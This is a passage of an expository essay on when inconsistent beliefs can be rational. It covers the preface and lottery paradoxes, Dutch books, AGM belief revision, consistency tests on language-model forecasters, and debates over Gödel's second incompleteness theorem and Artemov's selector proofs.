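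Henry Kyburg had described a similar puzzle, the lottery paradox, in 1961. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket is 99.9 per cent likely to lose. If that is enough for belief, we should believe of every ticket that it will lose, while also believing that one will win. Exactly one of the thousand beliefs about losing must be false. Some people deny that we really believe our ticket will lose, since we have only the odds to go on. That reply doesn't work so well for the author, who has researched each of her claims.

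### Giving up the conjunction rule

The author contradicts herself outright only if she also follows the conjunction rule, which says that anyone who believes P and believes Q should believe "P and Q". If she applied it 999 times, she would believe that everything in the book is true, which the preface denies. Kyburg and David Christensen both rejected the rule. Christensen argued in 2004 that logic constrains how confident we should be in our opinions, but that our all-or-nothing beliefs need not be consistent.

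Probability shows how the rule fails. Easwaran (2015) points out in *Dr. Truthlove* that if two claims are each 99 per cent likely, we can be sure only that their conjunction is at least 98 per cent likely. For three claims the figure is 97 per cent, and for a hundred there is no guarantee at all. More generally, the conclusion of a classically valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, so the chance that the conclusion is false is no greater than the sum of the chances that each premise is false.

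This limits explosion without changing the logic. At least one member of an inconsistent set must be false, so the members' chances of being false add up to at least 100 per cent. For the author they add up to 137 per cent, with 0.1 per cent for each of the thousand claims and 37 per cent for the preface. If the claims are logically independent, any derivation of an absurdity has to use all 1,001 beliefs, so such a derivation gives her no reason to accept the absurdity. She can still argue from a few claims at a time, since a conclusion that follows from two of them is at least 99.8 per cent likely.

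Defenders of consistency object that if conflicting beliefs could be rational, showing that someone's beliefs conflict would lose its force as a criticism. But a conflict among a few beliefs is still a strong reason to revise one, even if a conflict that arises only among a thousand may be no reason at all. By the same arithmetic as before, if two beliefs conflict, as with the entries about the patient's allergy, at least one is no more than 50 per cent likely to be true. The limit rises to 67 per cent for three beliefs and to about 99.9 per cent for the author's 1,001.

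Makinson was more cautious in 1965. He suggested that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the set is not, so she would have to change some of them to make the set rational. He admitted that this was perhaps unwelcome. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) listed the possibility of rational inconsistent belief among the lessons of the two paradoxes and looked for criteria for deciding when one may keep an inconsistent set.

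Others set stricter limits. *Rational Belief in the Impossible* (1991), a dissertation from the University of Rochester, argues that people can rationally believe an inconsistent set of statements only if they do not know that it is inconsistent. Most people would meet this condition, but the author in the preface paradox would not, because that author knows the beliefs cannot all be true. Carter and Goldstein, in *Getting Accurate about Knowledge*, start from the principle that making someone's evidence more accurate never reduces what they know. They show that, if this is right, nobody can be justified in believing claims that are inconsistent with each other. The principle is attractive, but anyone who finds the preface author's attitude reasonable could treat this result as a reason to doubt the principle.

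### Scoring beliefs for accuracy

If rational beliefs need not be consistent, we need another explanation for why it is usually a mistake to believe both a statement and its negation. Easwaran, partly in joint work with Branden Fitelson, looks for one in the value of having true beliefs. Suppose each true belief earns R points and each false one loses W points. Easwaran counts a set of beliefs as irrational if some other set would score at least as well in every possible case and better in at least one.

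Suppose a person's beliefs are scored by adding R for each true belief and subtracting W for each false one. In a lottery with three tickets and one winner, someone might believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also that one of the three will win. These four beliefs cannot all be true, but whichever ticket wins, three are true and one is false, so they score 3R − W. A cautious person who believes only that some ticket will win always scores R. If W is less than 2R, the inconsistent person does better than the cautious one in every case. A bolder person could believe that ticket 1 will win, that tickets 2 and 3 will lose, and that some ticket will win. Those beliefs are consistent, and they score 4R if ticket 1 wins, but only 2R − 2W if it doesn't.

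No alternative is a sure improvement if R and W are both 1. A belief then raises the average score over the three outcomes if it is more than 50 per cent likely, and lowers it if it is less likely than that. The inconsistent person believes exactly the statements that are more than 50 per cent likely, so no other set of beliefs has a higher average. A sure improvement would need a higher average, because it would score at least as well in every outcome and better in at least one.

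The same test rules out plainer contradictions. Believing both a statement and its negation always scores R − W, so believing neither is better if W is greater than R. A single belief of the form "A and not A" always scores −W. Easwaran's requirement therefore forbids the beliefs that look irrational but allows those in the author's preface.

In its basic form, Easwaran's account also has the obvious limitation of giving every belief the same weight, even though a false belief about a patient's allergy can be fatal and one about the year the hospital opened is probably harmless. Easwaran calls many of his assumptions somewhat implausible and discusses ways to relax them. Evidence counts in his account only because it helps us believe truths, so a lucky guess scores as well as a true belief based on years of research. Siscoe's *Accuracy Across Doxastic Attitudes* reviews other attempts to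 derive rules for belief from the value of accuracy. These attempts extend an approach that James Joyce introduced for degrees of confidence.

### Denying that these are full beliefs

One can also keep consistency as a requirement on belief by denying that the author fully believes everything in her book. On one version, she accepts the claims only to set out her position, as a defence lawyer accepts a client's innocence for the length of a trial. On another, which Easwaran attributes to Bayesians, people have only degrees of confidence, and "belief" is a loose word for a high degree. The author can then be 99.9 per cent confident of each claim and 63 per cent confident that at least one is false, without conflict.

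The Bayesian description is surely accurate, if incomplete. But if full belief requires something like certainty, we fully believe very little. Someone who leaves home at half past five because the shop closes at six might not count as believing that it closes then. Consistency would apply only to the few things we are certain of, and we would need another standard for the opinions we act on. The Bayesian standard is that degrees of confidence should obey the laws of probability.

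### Bets that lose whatever happens

Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. If she treats her probabilities as fair prices, she will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. She spends $1.20 and gets back $1, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If she had given each a probability of 0.4, a bookmaker could have bought both tickets from her for 80 cents and collected the dollar.

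A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti called degrees of belief coherent when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.4 to no rain is safe. By her own probabilities, any bets at those prices break even on average, so they cannot lose in every case.

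In classical logic, a contradiction entails every statement, so all inconsistent theories are equally useless, but the harm from incoherent probabilities depends on how incoherent they are. If someone's probabilities for rain and no rain add up to 1.2, and she buys a $1 bet on each at the matching price, she is sure to lose 20 cents. If she gives each a probability of 0.51, she loses only 2 cents. Even then, she loses money only if she meets somebody who knows her probabilities and wants to bet, although a bookmaker could repeat the bets.

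To compare people fairly, we have to limit the size of the bets, since tickets worth $100 would have cost her $20. In *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, Staffel (2015) compared several measures, including some based on the guaranteed loss under such a limit and others based on the distance to the nearest coherent probabilities. Staffel concluded that one loss measure and a corresponding distance measure were especially suitable.

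In our example, if the tickets' face values can total at most a dollar, the bookmaker does best to sell her two 50-cent tickets for 30 cents each, and she loses 10 cents. The nearest coherent probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, which differ from hers by 0.1 each. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use a standard result that the loss in dollars always equals the distance, if we measure distance by the largest change to any one probability.

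Moving towards coherence can also make us more accurate. Suppose we measure error by squaring the difference between each probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false) and adding the results. With 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain, the error is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains. With 0.55 for each it is 0.505, and with 0.5 for each it is 0.5. She is therefore sure to become more accurate even if she moves only part of the way to coherence. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel used results of this kind to argue that people who cannot be perfectly coherent still have a reason to come closer. Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* describes the result from Staffel's later book that, for any incoherent degrees of belief, some small move towards coherence is guaranteed both to make them more accurate and to reduce the sure loss.

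Not every move towards coherence improves accuracy. Probabilities of 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for no rain are coherent, but if the day is dry their error is 1.62, more than three times as large as before. The more coherent of two people is also not always the more accurate. Boris Babic argues, against De Bona and Staffel, that comparisons of rationality between incoherent people depend too much on luck. The safe direction is easy to find with two probabilities, but with thousands of connected opinions we would have to work out which combinations of them are possible, which can take an enormous amount of calculation.

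### Restoring consistency at every step

Makinson also helped to develop the best-known theory of how to stay consistent. He published it with Carlos Alchourrón and Peter Gärdenfors in 1985, and logicians call it AGM after their initials. An AGM believer has a set of full beliefs that contains everything that follows from it in classical logic. When a new statement p arrives, the believer revises the set in two steps:

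1. If "not p" follows from the old beliefs, give up enough of them that it no longer does, and no more than necessary.
2. Add p, along with everything that follows from p and the remaining beliefs.

The new set of beliefs always contains p, and it is consistent unless p contradicts itself. If p does not conflict with the old beliefs, all of them are kept.

Suppose a doctor believes that her patient is diabetic and that every diabetic patient needs a blood sugar test, so she concludes that he needs one. A specialist she trusts tells her that the patient doesn't need the test. If she accepts this, she has to give up either the diagnosis or the general rule, and logic alone doesn't determine which. AGM lets her rank her beliefs by how reluctant she is to give them up. If several ways of giving something up are equally good, she keeps only the beliefs that all of them preserve, much as in reasoning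 from maximal consistent subsets.

This is sensible advice when a few beliefs conflict, but it works badly for the author. Suppose she is equally attached to all thousand claims and accepts that at least one is false. Some of the equally good ways to restore consistency involve dropping any given claim, so she has to stop believing all of them. Yet even given that the book contains an error, each claim is still 99.84 per cent likely to be true. She could instead drop one claim at random, but it would almost certainly be a true one, and the mistake would remain.

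In the AGM theory of belief revision, a person cannot simply keep a contradiction among her beliefs. The theory counts everything that follows logically from her beliefs as something she also believes, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. A person with one minor conflict would therefore be in the same state as a person who believes everything.

### Could anyone check?

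To follow AGM exactly, a believer would have to notice every conflict among her beliefs. Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, used a calculation to show how unrealistic that is. One way to test a set of beliefs is with a truth table, which has a row for every combination of true and false among the basic statements. The set is consistent if all the beliefs are true in at least one row. Each additional basic statement doubles the number of rows, so n statements require 2ⁿ rows.

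Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. If the proton is 10⁻¹³ centimetres wide, the computer checks about 3 × 10²³ rows a second. In 20 billion years, his figure for the age of the universe, it could check just under 2 × 10⁴¹ rows. A set of 138 independent statements needs 2¹³⁸ rows, about 3.5 × 10⁴¹, so the computer could not finish. The calculation is correct, and newer measurements lower the limit slightly. With a universe 13.8 billion years old and a proton about 1.7 times as wide, the computer could check only about 8 × 10⁴⁰ rows, which is too few for 136 statements.

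Cherniak estimated that a human mind contains about three million elements. More than two million of these are memories, assuming we learn something new every waking minute for seventy years and forget nine-tenths of it.

The calculation shows only that truth tables are impractical. A truth table for a thousand unrelated statements needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows, but we can see at a glance that the statements are consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of checking a set of specifications for scheduling a conference or designing a circuit board. Programs for this kind of problem often handle many thousands of basic statements, because they can rule out huge numbers of combinations at once. But computer scientists know of no method that is fast in every case, and most doubt that one exists. The problem is harder still for beliefs that use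 "every" and "some" without restriction. Cherniak cites Alonzo Church's 1936 proof that no algorithm can always determine what follows from such premises, however long it runs.

So nobody can have a duty to make sure that all their beliefs are consistent. In his 1986 book *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak asked only that a rational person sometimes eliminate some of the inconsistencies that arise. This excuses the contradictions we have not found, but the author has already found hers, so she has to argue that every way of removing the contradiction would make her beliefs worse.

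### Does inconsistency predict error?

Researchers can use language models' forecasts to test how inconsistency and error are related. They can ask a model hundreds of connected questions in separate conversations and later compare its answers with what happened.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models' forecasts followed ten rules of consistency. They took 242 questions from prediction websites, generated 1,000 more from news articles, and combined these into groups of logically related questions. The simplest rule was that the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1. Another was that the probability of two events both happening should equal the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second if the first happens. For example, if a candidate has a 50 per cent chance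 of being nominated, and a 40 per cent chance of winning the election if nominated, the chance of both is 20 per cent. The researchers measured each violation by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

The models broke the rules often. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the test of opposites on 58 per cent of the prediction-website cases, where failing meant an inconsistency at least as bad as giving probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 to an event and its opposite. Across the models, those that were less consistent also tended to be less accurate. Accuracy here means the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome. These are some of the correlations between the guaranteed profit and the Brier score, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation:

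| Test | Prediction websites | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| One event, then another if the first happens | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten tests combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The test of opposites may be a poor guide because a forecaster could always pass it by answering 50 per cent to every question. Paleka and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested a limited range of models, and that better models may be both more consistent and more accurate. They left out forecasters that did worse than always guessing 50 per cent.

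They then tried to make GPT-4o mini a better forecaster by making it more consistent. Their program asked the model several connected questions and replaced its answers with the consistent ones that a bettor would have used to exploit the originals. The new answers did better on the consistency rules that the program enforced, but they did not reliably improve on other rules or become more accurate. We would expect this if the inconsistency was mostly a symptom of poor forecasting.

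Andrews and Sarkar applied the betting test to 15 more recent models. They gave each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges, with 14 separate questions about each of 100 cases. In one case a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The average guaranteed profit per dollar of bets ranged from 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2.

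When Andrews and Sarkar ranked the models by coherence and by Brier score, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. This figure should be read with some caution because the Brier scores were all between 0.197 and 0.216. Only 32 of the 105 pairs of models differed clearly in accuracy, while 101 differed clearly in coherence. Some of the models may also have learnt the actual returns in training. Coherence also does not guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who was certain that every share would rise by exactly 150 per cent would be coherent but almost always wrong.

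Small changes in how the questions were asked had a large effect on coherence. GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models, became less coherent when the user added "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". When it answered all 14 questions together, its incoherence almost disappeared. Similarly, people are probably more likely to notice that two opinions conflict when they have to state both at once.

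Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, compared answers from the same model, which avoids the problem that better models may be better at everything. One question was whether a textile plant would close, given conflicting reports from sources with different track records. The model estimated the probability of closure directly. In separate conversations, it estimated the probability that a particular newspaper was careful, and the probability of closure if it was and if it wasn't. These three estimates imply a probability of closure, which should match the direct estimate. The correct values for the three are 0.258, 0.114 and 0.374, so the implied probability is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

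GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had the smallest average gaps between their two figures, at 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. In all seven models that Potash tested, larger gaps correlated with larger errors in the direct estimate, with coefficients from 0.40 to 0.62. When a model's two figures disagreed badly, its average error was two to five times as large as when they nearly matched, though the two most coherent models had only six such disagreements in total.

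This relation is partly arithmetic. If two estimates of the same probability differ by 20 percentage points, their errors must add up to at least 20 points. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because both estimates can be wrong by the same amount. A large gap is a good reason to check an answer against something else, but a poor basis for correcting it, because the gap doesn't show which estimate to trust. When the two estimates differed widely, the direct one was usually the worse one for Gemini 3.8 Flash but the better one for Claude Haiku 5.5.

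## Can a reasoner prove that it is consistent?

Comparing a forecaster's answers can reveal an inconsistency, but no number of comparisons can show that none remain. A proof could rule out inconsistency, because it could cover every consequence of a theory at once. Hilbert wanted such proofs for all of mathematics, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, announced in 1931, limits what they can achieve.

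### Turning consistency into arithmetic

A theory of the whole numbers can refer only to numbers, so Gödel represented formulas and proofs as numbers. In a simple version of his method, every symbol gets a two-digit code, such as 11 for "0", 12 for "=" and 13 for "1". The formula "0 = 1" then has the code 111213. With another code to mark the end of each line, a whole proof becomes one long number. A program can decide whether a number is the code of a proof by checking the lines one at a time, and arithmetic can express any check a program can carry out.

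For a theory T, let Prov(A) be the arithmetical formula for "some number codes a proof of A in T". Let Con(T) be "not Prov(0 = 1)", the formula for "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T". Ruling out a proof of 0 = 1 is enough for consistency because, in classical logic, an inconsistent theory proves every formula.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that T does not prove Con(T), provided that T is consistent, that a program can recognise T's axioms, and that T has enough arithmetic to meet three conditions:

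1. If T proves A, then T proves Prov(A).
2. T proves that if Prov(if A then B) and Prov(A), then Prov(B).
3. T proves that if Prov(A), then Prov(Prov(A)).

The first condition holds because T can check any particular proof by calculation. The second holds because we can join a proof of "if A then B" to a proof of A and add B as a last line. The third requires T itself to carry out the argument for the first condition. This takes about a dozen tedious pages, according to a textbook chapter, *The Unprovability of Consistency*. Peano arithmetic (PA) meets all three conditions.

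The conditions rule out definitions of provability that make consistency trivial to prove. Suppose we replace Prov(A) with "Prov(A), and A is not the formula 0 = 1". If T is consistent, this picks out the same formulas as before. T can now prove that 0 = 1 is not "provable", but only because we wrote that into the definition. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, gives this example and notes that the new formula breaks the conditions. It fails the second, because T cannot show that 0 = 1 never follows from two "provable" formulas.

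### Löb's theorem

In 1955 Martin Löb showed that if T meets the conditions above and proves "if Prov(P), then P", then T already proves P. PA can therefore prove "if PA proves P, then P is true" only for the statements P that it already proves.

The proof resembles Curry's paradox, which used the sentence "If this sentence is true, the patient is three hundred years old." Gödel's coding lets us construct a similar sentence L about provability, and T proves that L is equivalent to "if Prov(L), then P". Suppose T also proves "if Prov(P), then P".

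1. Suppose Prov(L). By the third condition, Prov(Prov(L)) holds too.
2. L is equivalent to "if Prov(L), then P". So by the first two conditions, a proof of L and a proof of Prov(L) together yield a proof of P. T can follow this reasoning, so T proves "if Prov(L), then Prov(P)".
3. T proves "if Prov(P), then P", by assumption.
4. From lines 2 and 3, T proves "if Prov(L), then P".
5. That is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
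6. By the first condition, T proves Prov(L).
7. From lines 4 and 6, T proves P.

Curry's argument worked for every P without any further assumption, so it made a theory trivial. Löb's argument needs line 3, so T is safe as long as it proves "if Prov(P), then P" only for statements that it proves anyway. This restriction creates the Löbian obstacle for an agent that wants to prove its successor's reasoning correct.

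Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is "0 = 1". Suppose T proves Con(T), which is "not Prov(0 = 1)". Then T also proves "if Prov(0 = 1), then 0 = 1", because in classical logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. By Löb's theorem, T then proves 0 = 1, so T is inconsistent. Therefore, a consistent T does not prove Con(T).

### What the theorem does not show

The theorem gives us no reason to doubt that PA is consistent. PA's axioms are simple claims about the whole numbers, and anyone who thinks they are true should also think they are consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that the result concerns what one can derive in a particular formal system. We can add Con(PA) to PA as an axiom, and if PA is sound, so is the larger theory. The larger theory cannot prove its own consistency either, but we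 can add its consistency statement as a further axiom, and so on.

A proof of Con(T) in T would also be poor evidence that T is consistent. An inconsistent classical theory proves every statement, including its own consistency, so the proof would give someone who doubted T no reason to trust it. If T meets Gödel's conditions, the proof would show that T is inconsistent.

A consistent theory can also prove, falsely, that it is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), so adding "not Con(PA)" as an axiom gives a consistent theory. This new theory proves that some number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1, but for each particular number 0, 1, 2 and so on, it also proves that the number is not the code of such a proof.

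The theorem did more damage to Hilbert's plan to prove mathematics consistent by simple reasoning. If set theory cannot prove its own consistency, then no weaker theory contained in it can prove set theory consistent either. Someone who doubts set theory's consistency would need a proof from a theory not contained in it, and might well doubt that theory more.

### Partial ways round

In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that PA is consistent by using a principle that PA lacks. His proof uses ordinals, which continue the whole numbers with ω, then ω + 1, and much later ω², ω to the power ω, and taller towers of ωs. The first ordinal above all these towers is ε₀. Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every proof in PA, and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another such proof with a smaller ordinal. If PA had a proof of a contradiction, repeating this step would give a sequence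 of ordinals below ε₀ that decreases forever. The principle that PA lacks rules out such a sequence.

PA can prove this last principle for the ordinals below any particular tower, but not for all the ordinals below ε₀ at once. *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) says that such proofs require new axioms, and that the resulting system is incomplete too. However, Gentzen's assumptions do not include all of PA. He applied the new principle only to properties that a program can check, whereas PA allows induction for properties of any complexity. His proof can therefore reassure someone who finds long descending sequences easier to judge than PA's more complicated uses of induction.

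A theory may be able to prove something weaker than its full consistency, namely that no proof of at most m symbols leads to a contradiction. One method is to check every string up to that length, but an alphabet of 20 symbols gives about 10¹³⁰ strings of 100 symbols. Pavel Pudlák found a method that gives much shorter proofs. A proof of m symbols contains only formulas of at most m symbols, and theories such as PA can define truth for formulas of limited size. They can then prove that every line of such a proof is true and that 0 = 1 is false. Grobner reports that, for PA and for ZF, the standard set theory, the length of Pudlák's proofs grows only as a polynomial in m.

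A proof that no short derivation reaches a contradiction would be enough for a reasoner that never uses very long proofs, much as anyone whose proofs stay below the bound in Parikh's theorem is safe. But Pudlák's short proofs of this rely on the axioms whose consistency is in question, so they wouldn't convince someone who doubts those axioms. Checking all 10¹³⁰ strings would convince a doubter, but there are too many to check.

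Dan Willard, a computer scientist, designed consistent theories that assert their own consistency. They are too weak for Gödel's argument, which needs codes for proofs about other proofs, and these codes grow quickly. As in Parikh's theory, repeated squaring reaches huge numbers far sooner than repeated doubling. Willard's theories take subtraction and division as basic and do not prove that any two numbers have a product. Each has an axiom stating that no proof from its axioms, this one included, leads to a contradiction. In the versions that prove that any two numbers have a sum, the axiom covers only proofs that do not establish a lemma and then reuse it. To cover ordinary proofs, Willard had to give up that theorem too.

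Such a theory can prove its own consistency in one line, by citing the axiom that asserts it. The hard part was showing that adding the axiom does not create a contradiction, which Willard did with a proof outside the theory. That proof, rather than the one-line proof, is the reason to trust the theory. His work also shows how much arithmetic a theory can include without Gödel's theorem applying to it.

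Robert Meyer kept addition and multiplication and changed the logic. In the 1970s he studied relevant arithmetic, which combines Peano's axioms with the relevant logic R, and gave an elementary proof that this theory does not prove 0 = 1. He interpreted the theory in a world with only two numbers, 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. An equation between different numbers is only false, and an equation between a number and itself is both true and false. Peano's axiom that no number plus one equals zero is at least true here, even though 1 + 1 = 0, because that equation is both true and false and so is its negation. The other axioms are also at least true, and the rules of R never lead from statements that are at least true to one that is only false. Since "0 = 1" is only false, the theory does not prove it.

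Proving that 0 = 1 is not a theorem would establish consistency in classical arithmetic, but not in relevant arithmetic, where a contradiction need not lead to 0 = 1. In Meyer's two-number world, both "0 = 0" and "0 ≠ 0" are at least true, so his argument leaves open whether the theory proves both. If PA is consistent, the theory does not prove both, since all its theorems are also theorems of PA. But Meyer hoped to avoid assuming that PA is consistent.

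The theory is also weaker than Meyer had hoped. In 1992 he and Harvey Friedman found a theorem of PA about the remainders of square numbers that relevant arithmetic does not prove. As a result, for some A and B, relevant arithmetic proves "A or B" and "not A" but not B, so its users cannot rely on disjunctive syllogism even for its own theorems.

### Artemov's proposal

All these approaches accept that Con(PA) is the right formula for expressing PA's consistency. Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, disputes this. He argued in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) that PA can prove its own consistency, and he developed the argument in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), published in a journal in 2025.

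Let C(n) be the statement that the number n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. Con(PA) is the single formula "for every x, C(x)". Artemov thinks consistency is instead the series C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, with one statement for each number. If PA is consistent, it proves every statement in the series, because checking one number is a finite calculation. Artemov agrees that this alone is not enough, and asks for a selector proof, which has two parts:

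- The selector is a program that takes any n and produces a proof of C(n) in PA.
- The verifier is a proof in PA that the selector always succeeds.

His selector works much like Pudlák's short proofs. Given a derivation D, it finds a limit on the complexity of the formulas in D and uses a definition of truth for formulas up to that limit. It then produces a proof that every line of D is true and that 0 = 1 is not, so D does not end in 0 = 1. Derivations with more complex formulas need new definitions, and the method does not yield a proof of Con(PA) because no single arithmetical formula defines truth for all arithmetical formulas.

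The 2024 paper gives an example that Artemov credits to a question from M. Vardi. The theory U is built in stages, starting with PA, adding Con(PA) as an axiom, then adding the consistency of the result, and so on forever. Any proof in U uses only finitely many axioms, so it belongs to some stage of the construction. The consistency of that stage is an axiom of the next one, so no proof in U ends in 0 = 1. Artemov accepts this as a proof of U's consistency by means of U. Yet U does not prove Con(U), because each derivation needs a different axiom and no single proof in U can use them all.

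Artemov supports his definition by pointing to ordinary mathematical practice. Textbooks claim that PA proves the principle of complete induction, which lets us assume that a property holds for all numbers smaller than x when proving that it holds for x. PA has no single formula for this principle, because it covers every property that the language can express. The textbook proof is a recipe that works for each property separately, which makes it a selector proof. Consistency is different because PA does have a single formula for it, of the same kind that mathematicians use for other claims about all numbers.

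Artemov rejects that formula because PA has unintended interpretations. Besides 0, 1, 2 and so on, these contain extra "numbers" larger than all of them. In some of these interpretations Con(PA) is false, because an extra number satisfies the formula for being the code of a proof of 0 = 1. No extra number codes a real proof, since real proofs are finite. Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, concludes that Con(PA) is a stronger claim than consistency. Adding Con(PA) to PA's axioms makes new theorems provable, but adding the series does not.

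The paper also gives a proof in PA that consistency is equivalent to the series. Formally, the proof shows that Con(PA) is equivalent to "every statement in the series is true". PA proves neither formula, so the equivalence does not make consistency any easier to prove.

### The replies

When the first version appeared, Chow (2019, *Forward*) wrote on the logicians' mailing list that he thought this kind of thing had long been known. He compared it to Michael Detlefsen's earlier attempt to rescue Hilbert's program, which had not convinced him. Heck (2019, *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*) made a sharper objection. A theory T is "Artemov consistent" if, for every n, T proves C(n), the statement that n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in T. A weak part of PA can prove that every theory with basic arithmetic has this property, even the inconsistent theory PA plus 0 = 1. If T is inconsistent,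 it proves everything, including C(n). If T is consistent, no n is the code of such a proof, and T can confirm this for each n by calculation.

Artemov replied that this was a misunderstanding, because the paper had presented that notion as worse than its actual proposal. Heck answered that the proof in the paper was just an informal proof of the same claim.

Later papers address this objection. *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov 2026) describes a trivial selector that follows Heck's two cases. If x is the code of a proof of 0 = 1, the selector uses explosion to derive C(x), and otherwise it checks x by calculation. PA proves that this selector always succeeds. Artemov excludes it because it gives no reason to think that the first case never happens. He requires a selector to come from a genuine informal proof of consistency. He points out that defenders of Con(PA) also rely on informal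 judgement when they reject artificial formulas that PA can prove. This is a fair reply, but it means that PA's proof that a selector succeeds is not enough to distinguish a good consistency proof from a worthless one.

In *Properties of Selector Proofs*, Gadsby (2025) declines to judge Artemov's philosophical claim but proves a result that clarifies it. For any property P that a program can check, T has a selector proof that every number has P exactly when T proves "if Con(T), then every number has P". When P is the property "is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in T", this becomes "if Con(T), then Con(T)", which every theory proves.

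The result also explains why PA has no selector proof that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, a limit that Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire found independently. If PA had one, it would prove "if Con(PA), then Con(PA + Con(PA))", and so PA + Con(PA) would prove its own consistency, contrary to Gödel's theorem. Selector proofs can still be useful for other theories. Gadsby describes how Anton Freund and Fedor Pakhomov used them to show that certain extensions of PA are consistent if PA is.

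Harald Grobner's paper extends selector proofs to ZF and many other theories. Given a derivation, his selector lists the finitely many axioms the derivation uses and produces a proof that those axioms are consistent. Grobner is sympathetic to Artemov and thinks it is misleading to treat Con(T) as the only way for a theory to handle its consistency uniformly. But he writes that selector proofs do not challenge Gödel's theorem. In his view, the theorem shows the difference between a theory producing a proof for each derivation by one method and proving a single formula that covers all derivations.

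Artemov goes further, and in the 2026 paper calls the thesis that consistency is unprovable "dead as a foundational barrier". He uses a lemma of Gadsby's to identify what Gödel's theorem does forbid. If all of a selector's proofs came from one finite set of PA's axioms, PA could combine them into a proof of Con(PA), which the theorem rules out. A selector for consistency therefore has to keep drawing on new axioms as the derivations become more complicated.

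Nobody in this exchange disputes that PA does not prove Con(PA), or that PA proves that Artemov's selector always works. The disagreement is about whether the second fact amounts to a proof of consistency in PA. PA proves that, for every x, the selector produces a proof of C(x). To conclude that C(x) is true for every x, we have to assume that C(x) is true whenever PA proves it. PA can prove this assumption for any particular number, but it cannot prove the general statement that it holds for all numbers.

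Gadsby's result implies that allowing the step in general would let us establish exactly the same checkable generalisations as adding Con(PA) to PA. Artemov does not allow it, so selector proofs add no new theorems to PA. However, the selector then gives a doubter little help, because we can check that a particular derivation does not end in 0 = 1 by reading its last line.

Artemov's usage, in which a selector proof is enough, would also require logicians to say that PA proves Goodstein's theorem. Gadsby shows that PA has a selector proof of this theorem, which says that every Goodstein sequence eventually reaches zero, even if it first grows enormously. Logicians regard the theorem as a standard example of a truth that PA cannot prove, although PA can prove each case.

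The 2026 paper responds to the charge that a self-proof is worthless by saying that the informal proof gives the reason to believe in consistency, and the formal version confirms that it uses no axioms beyond PA's. This is reasonable, and someone who accepts PA can learn from the informal proof why no derivation ends in 0 = 1. Artemov claims too much when he adds that we can now trust PA by checking one finite certificate instead of infinitely many derivations. A program that checked the certificate would confirm that the selector always produces proofs in PA, but the user would still need a reason to trust those proofs.

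### Minds, machines and infallibility

In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas used Gödel's work to argue that minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later defended a similar argument. Suppose a machine can prove exactly the theorems of some consistent theory T. Gödel's method gives a sentence G that is equivalent to "T does not prove G". Because T is consistent, it does not prove G, so G is true, and we can see this although the machine cannot prove it. Since we could do the same for any machine, Lucas concluded that no machine is equivalent to a human mind.

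Hilary Putnam had already identified the weak point in this argument in 1960. We can prove that if T is consistent, then G is true, but T can prove that too, as the usual proof of the second incompleteness theorem shows. To conclude that G is true, we must also know that T is consistent. We may know this for PA, but a theory that captured everything a human mathematician could prove would be vastly more complicated, and Lucas gave no reason to think that we could recognise it as consistent. People can't easily vouch even for their own consistency, since the author who expects mistakes in her book knows that her beliefs cannot all be true.

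Lucas answered that our contradictions are mistakes, which we correct when we notice them, and not part of how we reason. He may be right, but a machine could also notice and correct its contradictions, and doing so is not the same as knowing that none remain.

In a 1951 lecture quoted in *The Unprovability of Consistency*, Gödel drew the more careful conclusion that nobody can consistently claim to be mathematically certain both that certain axioms are all correct and that they contain all of mathematics. Anyone certain that the axioms are correct would also see that they are consistent. Their consistency does not follow from the axioms, so the axioms would not contain all of mathematics. A mind could still be a machine whose axioms it cannot recognise as correct.

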